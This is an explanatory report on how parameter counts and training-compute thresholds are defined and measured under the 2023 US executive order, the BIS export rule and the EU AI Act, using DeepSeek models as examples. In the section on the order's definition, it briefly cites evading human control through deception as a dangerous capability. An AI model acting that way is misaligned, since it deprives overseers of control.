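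Model names can be even less accurate. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Its name suggests eight times seven billion, or 56 billion, but only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies, and the experts share everything else. A rule based on the name would use the wrong parameter count, whether 7 billion or 56 billion.

Google's Gemma 3n E4B has about 8 billion parameters. The E stands for "effective", and the 4B means that the model can run in about as much fast memory as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, because a device can keep the rest in slower storage. The name helps someone judge whether the model will fit on a phone, but it would mislead a regulator who took 4B as the total number of parameters.

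File size is also a poor guide, because it changes with the number of bits used per parameter even though the parameter count stays the same. At 16 bits each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes. DeepSeek published them mostly in FP8, which needs about half of that, and a 4-bit version would need about a quarter. Software often packs two 4-bit numbers into one byte, so a program that counts each stored byte as one parameter would find only half of them.

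Even a correct parameter count doesn't measure how much text the developer used for training, which varies enormously. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Qwen3-1.7B took more, with a hundredth as many parameters. In the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22. Only the smaller model is above the 10^23 line that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models.

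### A 2026 model next to the threshold

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation, two models that anyone can download. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

| Model | 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
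|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

For V4-Pro, the wrong formula gives a result above even the American threshold of 10^26. The right one gives a result 3 per cent below the European threshold, so details that made no difference for V3 determine which side of that threshold V4-Pro falls on. V3's full count was about 18 per cent higher than the short formula's result, mainly because of attention and the later training stages. If V4-Pro's full count were higher by the same proportion, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

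That comparison is only rough. V4 has a new attention design that needs much less compute on long texts, which should reduce the extra compute. But DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into the final one, and some of that work may count as well. V4-Pro probably took more than 10^25 operations, since anything over 3 per cent extra is enough, but confirming this would require DeepSeek's own chip records, not just the published parameter and token counts.

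### What can be checked, and what it is worth

Anyone who has a model's weights, the stored values of its parameters, can count the parameters exactly. The weights are stored in tables of known dimensions, so the count is the sum of the tables' sizes. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts V3's parameters layer by layer and gets 671 billion, the same as DeepSeek's figure. Counting the active parameters also requires knowing how many experts each token is sent to, which DeepSeek publishes with the model.

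Unlike parameter count, training compute can't be read off the weights. Each training step changes the parameters' values but adds no new parameters, and the finished file does not record the number of steps. A copy of V3 saved after 10 trillion tokens would have had the same 671 billion parameters as the final version, in tables of the same dimensions, but would have taken only two-thirds of the pre-training compute.

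DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero by training the base version of V3 further. According to Epoch AI, the further training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. R1-Zero still has the same architecture and number of parameters as V3, so the two models can't be distinguished by parameter count.

An outsider can make only a rough estimate of compute from a model's performance, because performance also depends on the quality of the text and the training methods. A better estimate requires the number of tokens or the chip records. The developer holds both, and Erben and colleagues note that the developer may regard the size of its dataset as a trade secret. The calculations for V3 are possible only because DeepSeek chose to publish these numbers.

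A parameter count is a poor basis for deciding who has a legal duty, because it is easy to game. If DeepSeek had given each of V3's expert layers 512 experts to choose from instead of 256, and still sent each token to eight of them, the model would have had about 1.3 trillion parameters but needed hardly any more computation per token. Both the 2023 US executive order and the AI Act mention parameters, and the count may still be worth collecting because an inspector with access to the weights can easily verify it.

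Compute is not a reliable guide to ability, even though it measures work that somebody had to pay for. V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base version was the strongest open base model then available. Ranking the two models by compute therefore gives the wrong order, although ranking them by total parameters, 671 billion for V3 and 405 billion for Llama, happens to give the right one.

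V4-Flash has fewer total and active parameters than V3, and about a quarter less compute by the short formula. But in DeepSeek's tests, its base version beat that of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks. A threshold set just below V3's size in 2024, whether in parameters or in operations, could therefore have failed to cover the better model in 2026.

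## The 2023 US executive order: parameters in the definition, operations in the reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order "the first living example of a compute threshold". The order used parameter count in its definition and training operations in its reporting rule. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, would have been far above the first threshold and far below the second.

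### The definition

The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets five conditions:

- its training data is broad
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data (by predicting the next token, for example) without human labels
- it contains "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- it applies across a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so

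The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards against these uses.

The last condition, on dangerous performance, states the concern directly, and the parameter count is a rough filter for size. The order doesn't specify how to measure either, or who should judge whether performance is dangerous. "Tens of billions" plainly includes a model with 70 billion parameters, but lawyers could argue about one with 13 billion. The word "contains" suggests total parameters, though the order doesn't distinguish total from active ones. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that AI researchers generally use the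 term "foundation model" without a parameter condition.

### The reporting duty

Companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for this duty and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used "primarily biological sequence data", such as gene and protein sequences.

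The order counts integer operations (on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't lower its count by training partly in an integer format. But it defines an operation of either kind as any mathematical operation "or assignment". In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name, and the usual formulas for training compute don't count assignments. A company that read the definition literally would therefore have reached a higher total than those formulas give.

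The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small specialised model can be dangerous in biology. If "primarily" means more than half, a model trained on 51 per cent biological data had to be reported above 10^23 operations, but one trained on 49 per cent only above 10^26. A developer just above the 50 per cent mark could have qualified for the higher threshold by adding ordinary text to its training data.

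### How the two clauses could disagree

Most models on which the two tests disagree are like V3: they pass the parameter condition but fall below the reporting threshold. Llama 3.1 405B easily has enough parameters, but its training used only about 4 × 10^25 operations. Even GPT-3 passes the parameter condition, with about a three-hundredth of the operations that would require reporting.

Any language model above the compute threshold was almost certain to meet the parameter condition too, which made that condition redundant for deciding who had to report. By the short formula, a dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens (as many as Qwen3-1.7B) needs about 460 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations. A model with 9 billion parameters would need about 1,850 trillion tokens.

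The parameter condition is not redundant for biological models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. That is above the reporting threshold for biological models, but the model has fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires. It arguably fails two other conditions, because genetic sequences aren't broad data and the model has few uses outside biology.

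Whether this developer had to report depends on how the clauses fit together, and the order is unclear about that. The duty falls on companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, which suggests that a model has to meet the definition and also exceed the line. But the interim rule covers "any model" above the line. The second reading seems better, because under the first one the biological line would cover almost nothing.​​

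### A separate test for computing clusters

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total like 10^26. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

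A cluster a tenth as fast would take about 290 days at the same utilisation. A company willing to wait that long could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster it didn't have to report. A company with a very large cluster and only small models would have had to report the cluster but not the models. The advantage of the cluster test is that the data centre exists before the training run, and an inspector can visit it.

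To count as one cluster, the machines had to be in a single data centre and "transitively" connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that two machines without a direct link still counted as connected if a chain of these links joined them. Link speed matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

The order didn't specify which number format to use for a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, or whether to assume sparsity. A cluster of Nvidia H100s would reach the threshold with about 101,000 chips at the 16-bit speed, 51,000 at the 8-bit speed, or 25,000 at the 8-bit speed with sparsity.

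Another clause combined the tests. It directed the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model counted as having that potential if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the cluster test. A foreign customer could have avoided this clause by using a slower cluster for longer.

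### Why 10^26?

The order gives no reason for the figure. The best official evidence is the Commerce Department's September 2024 notice of a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), which states that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The drafters may well have wanted a line just above existing models, so that the duty would start with the next generation, but that is an inference from the result.

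The cost of such a run also suggests that few companies could have afforded one. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimates that the chip time for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs. He assumes H100 chips at $2 an hour, achieving 800 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek achieved 385 trillion on the similar H800. At that speed, the run would cost about $144 million, or $216 million with the allowance.

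Grok 3, the first notable model above the order's general threshold, appeared a month after the order was revoked, so the threshold never applied to a released model publicly known to exceed it. It could still have applied to models that companies only intended to develop, since the reporting duty covered those too.

### The proposed quarterly rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started collecting information with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Its September proposal would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter if they planned any training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days.

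| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological data | over 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | over 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | a single data centre | no condition |

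BIS kept the general figure without explaining it, but improved the counting by adding a note that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which matches the convention engineers use. The proposal also defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning.

The reporting rule applies to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, but it doesn't specify whether to add the stages of training together. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later training, the total would be above the threshold, but the developer could argue that the stages were two separate runs, each below it.

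The proposal also leaves unclear how the definition relates to the threshold. Its introduction describes the requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, but the rule itself covers any training run above 10^26 operations and doesn't mention parameters.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect company records and premises, so officials could in principle have checked a reported figure. But the proposed rule was never finalised, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the rule.

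### The export rule

A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule with much heavier consequences, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) to any country. BIS argued that anyone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception, subject to conditions. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

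The threshold was again 10^26 operations, but BIS tied it partly to the best open-weight models, which the rule exempted. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes the threshold as adjustable. Tying it to open-weight models makes sense, because blocking the export of a closed model achieves little when anyone abroad can download an equally good open one. But as with other relative definitions, a company's status can change when somebody else publishes a model.

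The rule also set a relative limit for fine-tuning. Approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model outside the allied countries if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26, and rose to 10^26, equal to the threshold, for a model trained with 4 × 10^26.

The export rule was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so revoking the executive order did not cancel it. But exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May 2025, and shortly before that date BIS announced it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The licence requirement for model weights therefore never took practical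 effect.

### A provisional figure becomes a default

By mid-2025 the order, the proposed reporting rule and the export rule were all gone or unenforced. The White House issued another order on the subject in June 2026 but published no compute figure. Later state laws, including California's SB 53, reuse the 10^26 figure.

The order treated 10^26 operations as a stopgap for the Commerce Department to replace and then keep up to date. The department never replaced it, and the federal duty to update it ended with the order. Virtually every model in 2024 was below the threshold, but Epoch AI expects the number of models above it to keep growing. Lawmakers who reuse the threshold get a figure that companies already know how to plan around, but they can't rely on the order to justify choosing 10^26.

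## The EU AI Act: from one billion parameters to 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, like the US order, mentions both parameters and operations. Recital 98, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, treats models as general enough to count as general-purpose AI models if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, converted the parameter figure into a compute figure. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

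Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Article 51 of the Act sets the 10^25 threshold, whereas the 10^23 figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who ignores the 10^23 figure takes a risk.

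### Is a billion parameters the same as 10^23 operations?

The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one number, so that one threshold can do the work of two. It chose 10^23 as roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The short formula gives the amount of data:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

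A model with one billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Larger models reach the threshold with much less text.

| Parameters (dense model) | Tokens needed for 10^23 | Tokens needed for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 240 trillion |
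| 70 billion | 240 billion | 24 trillion |
| 405 billion | 41 billion | 4.1 trillion |

The old parameter test and the new compute test agree only if developers train small models for a very long time. A model with seven billion parameters and two trillion training tokens passes the recital's figure of one billion parameters, but its training took only 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is below the 10^23 threshold. The Commission's example with 600 million parameters falls below the recital's figure but passes the compute threshold.

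The Commission supports its threshold of 10^23 operations with estimates for eight unnamed models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, all but one of which are at or above it. It had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, when the list included several models below 10^23. It then dropped those models as unrepresentative of the ones the Act is meant for, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That reason is fair, but dropping them also made the short list fit the new threshold better.

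One of the eight estimates is also doubtful. For a language model with one billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours by the H100's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the short formula, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list. Either the chips ran far below 50 per cent utilisation or they spent much of their time on something else. Training the model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 9 × 10^22 operations, which is below the 10^23 threshold.

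Errors of this size matter less than they would under a strict rule, because the Commission calls the test "indicative". A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 operations, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A model below 10^23 can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, called the criterion fairly straightforward. It is for most language models, since a chatbot clearly performs many different tasks.

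### What happens at 10^25

A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describing the estimation method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep track of the total, even after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold.

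Early notification is possible because companies reserve chips well in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers send a first notice when they commit the chips, typically three or four weeks before training, and fuller notices after training and once the model is final. The regulator can learn from the first notice that a model is coming, but little about its risks.

When it notifies the European Commission, the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its compute. The usual argument is that the model won't match the most advanced ones, and the developer can support it with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts of them. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission will take into account how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations. It won't accept safeguards as a reason, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the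 risk. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

This option is less useful for older models because the guidelines provide for the argument only at notification, when the Commission compares the model with others of that time. A model becomes easier to distinguish from the most advanced ones as it ages, but it's unclear whether a developer who notified in 2025 could reopen the question in 2027 just because rival models have improved.

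The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. No particular parameter count triggers designation automatically. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. The guidelines describe no such regular review for models that the Act covers because of their compute.

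The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from most of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. An open model that crosses the threshold can also lose this exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, could lose it because its training probably took a few per cent more than 10^25 operations.

The threshold can change without a new law. Article 51(3) of the European Union's *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure it adopts alone under a power the legislators gave it. Under the Act's current procedure, the new figure takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either can extend to six.

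### What "cumulative" compute includes

The proposed US reporting rule left it unclear whether to add pre-training and later training together. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, so the stages do add up. The European Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life. A model released at 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore pass 10^25 if its developer used another 3 × 10^24 to improve it. (Recital 111 of the Act refers only to work done "prior to deployment", so a developer could dispute whether updates after release count.)

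What counts as "cumulative" compute depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, the developer counts all compute that improved the model's capabilities, including compute used outside training in the narrow sense, apart from a list of exceptions. The same model can therefore have two different correct totals.

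| Work | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic training data that is public | no |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | no |
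| Safety tests and other evaluations | no |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI system has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find the best 10.

Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute. Language models that learn to reason by trying problems many times have a similar pattern, in different proportions.

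Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They would count the compute for AlphaGo Zero's games, which were useful mainly to the version of the system that played them, but not for a general set of worked mathematics problems. They argue that an inspector can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, and that a company's total shouldn't depend on whether it made or bought its data. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the work to include, and the Commission followed the recital.

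The exception for public data is easy to exploit. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate data and 9 × 10^24 to train a model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the total for the same model falls to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Few companies would want to give such data to competitors, but one that already publishes its models' weights might not mind.

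Distillation lowers the count much more. Suppose a parent model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and uses 500 billion parameters per token. Generating a trillion tokens of private training text with it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 in total. Training a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 2.7 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 3.7 × 10^24, well below the 10^25 threshold, because the parent's training doesn't count. The same exception probably covers the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro, so only the text they generated for it would add to V4-Pro's total.

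The Commission doesn't explain in the guidelines why it leaves out the parent model's compute, but including it would be awkward. A company that distilled one parent into ten small models would have to count the parent's compute ten times, and even a tiny model would be above 10^25 operations if its parent was. Because of the exception, however, the count omits compute that produced much of the smaller model's ability.

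Merging has the opposite problem. Developers can combine models by averaging their parameters, and the Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights that go into the result. Erben and colleagues point out that a merged model's capabilities don't grow in proportion to this total, and they would at least count any shared compute once. Suppose two models start from the same base, which took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and each gets another 10^24 operations of training. Adding their separate totals gives 1.2 × 10^25, while counting the base once gives 7 × 10^24. The guidelines don't specify which calculation to use, and only the first puts the merged model above the 10^25 threshold.

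### A margin of 30 per cent

Developers can count operations from the model's design or from the hardware, though chip logs also include the repeated calculations that the Commission lets developers leave out. Under either method, they must believe their estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions.

A reported figure of 2.3 × 10^25 therefore means a true total of about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, which is above the threshold throughout. The margin matters for reported figures between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The short formula puts V4-Pro in that range, at 9.7 × 10^24. The guidelines don't explain what a developer in that range should do, beyond watching the total closely. A cautious company would notify, but a less cautious one could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

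Erben and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, in which developers calculate the total both ways and report the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures). If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18 per cent above the lower one. A regulator could also investigate when the two estimates were far apart. To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. The Commission asks for only one estimate and has no general allowance for leaving out small items, though its 30 per cent margin has a similar effect.

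### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that work with AI models in Europe fine-tune an existing model for a purpose such as answering legal questions, rather than training one from scratch. If they all had to meet every duty of a model developer, the Act would cover a great many small firms. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the "provider" of a modified model, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for it, only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

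The rule is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. If the new training uses all the parameters in the same way as the original training, a third of the original compute covers a third of the original number of tokens, whatever the model's size.

Suppose a company modifies DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the short formula:

- The threshold for the modification is a third of that, or 1.1 × 10^24 operations.
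- Each token of further training takes 6 × 37 billion, or 2.2 × 10^11 operations.
- The company would therefore need about 4.9 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of V3's 14.8 trillion.

A fine-tuning project with 10 billion tokens would use about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.2 per cent of the threshold. The threshold is a third of V3's training compute, or about 930,000 chip-hours, which would cost nearly $2 million at $2 an hour. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach it now and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

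A company that does pass the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties.

The one-third rule can miss modifications that change a model greatly with much less compute. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3 with about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training, and R1-Zero was far better at mathematics. The rule didn't apply because DeepSeek was modifying its own model. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the threshold, even though the Commission wants the rule to catch any "significant change" in a model's capabilities. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as the provider, but the company could not have foreseen that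 from the figure.

Modifiers often don't know the original model's compute because its developer keeps the figure secret. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek had published nothing about V3's training, the company in the example would have reached its threshold after only 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. For a secret model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, the substitute figure is 50 times lower than a third of the real one, so modifiers would reach it much sooner.

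Whether the Commission must be notified can also depend on which company adds compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations isn't presumed to pose systemic risk. If its developer adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If another company adds the same amount, this is 31 per cent of the original compute, so that company isn't a provider under the rule and neither company has to notify the Commission.

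### How many models are above the thresholds

Many models already exceeded 10^23 operations when the Commission chose that figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at no fewer than 324 in May 2025. These models are difficult to count because many are obscure and fewer than half met Epoch's criteria for a "notable" model.

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which named 33 models by mid-2025. It leaves out fine-tuned variants and includes another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33, mostly ones whose developers published parameter and token counts. For many others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2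 on average.

Inflection's language model Inflection-2.5 illustrates the difficulty. The company reported that the model took 40 per cent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch lists it at 10^25 anyway, because Inflection had reported that figure for its previous model and Inflection-2.5 performed better. This is a sensible guess for a database, but a regulator would need the company's records.

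Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the numbers will grow. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would increase about fourfold a year. They then assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of this compute would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

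| By the end of | Models above 10^25 (median and 90% range) | Models above 10^26 (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

As a check, Kumar and Manning ran their method for 2020 to 2023, and the real counts were all within its ranges. They had used the same years to build the method, though, and some of the ranges were very wide, which weakens this evidence. Their figures also don't directly count the models that the Act covers. Some of the models won't be on sale in Europe, which makes the forecast too high, while modified versions and models missing from Epoch's database make it too low.

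Other forecasts also show rapid growth, but their numbers vary too widely for an agency to decide how many staff to hire. Epoch's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but its cautious and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges across those dates run from 25 to 2,007.

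### A threshold that follows the largest training run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest run, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. A regulator could look up the largest known run every three months and apply the resulting threshold to models trained in the next three. Kumar and Manning forecast that this threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Across those years, the 90 per cent ranges have a lowest bound of 6 and a highest of 35.

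The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so under this approach the threshold in mid-2025 would have been a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure reach that level. GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, would have fallen below it, although it was still widely used.

A stable number of models is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff. It also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But as with other relative definitions, a model can leave the category without becoming safer.

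Erben and colleagues raise further objections. Developers would find it hard to plan, since another company's announcement could change their duties, and a leading company could time its announcements to move the threshold. The threshold would also depend on a figure that the leading company may not publish. If outsiders' estimate of the largest run is wrong by a factor of two, so is the threshold for everybody else. A threshold that rises with the largest run also does not account for better algorithms.

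### Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold

Governments and experts began pressing to change the threshold before the extra duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

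An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, though he expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

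The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and adds new prohibitions, but does not change the threshold in Article 51. The threshold was therefore still 10^25 operations on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because of the objection period, a delegated act changing the threshold, if adopted that month, would normally have taken effect in November at the earliest.

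The main argument for raising the threshold is that it covers too many models. 10^25 operations no longer distinguish the most advanced models, since Grok 3 took 46 times as many in early 2025. Many companies can also afford a 10^25 run, as the chip time would cost about $7 million at the prices Clark used for the US threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, even 10^26 would cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, so a single increase wouldn't keep the number down for long.

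Two arguments for keeping the current threshold do not seem very strong against a one-off increase. The first is that developers have already planned around it. But a higher threshold removes duties, so it can hardly catch a developer unprepared, and predictability is a better argument against changing the figure often. The second is that a company with a weak model can rebut the presumption. That works for a few exceptional models, but if 50 developers do it, each has to assemble evidence and the Commission has to write 50 reasoned decisions, while the extra duties apply in the meantime.

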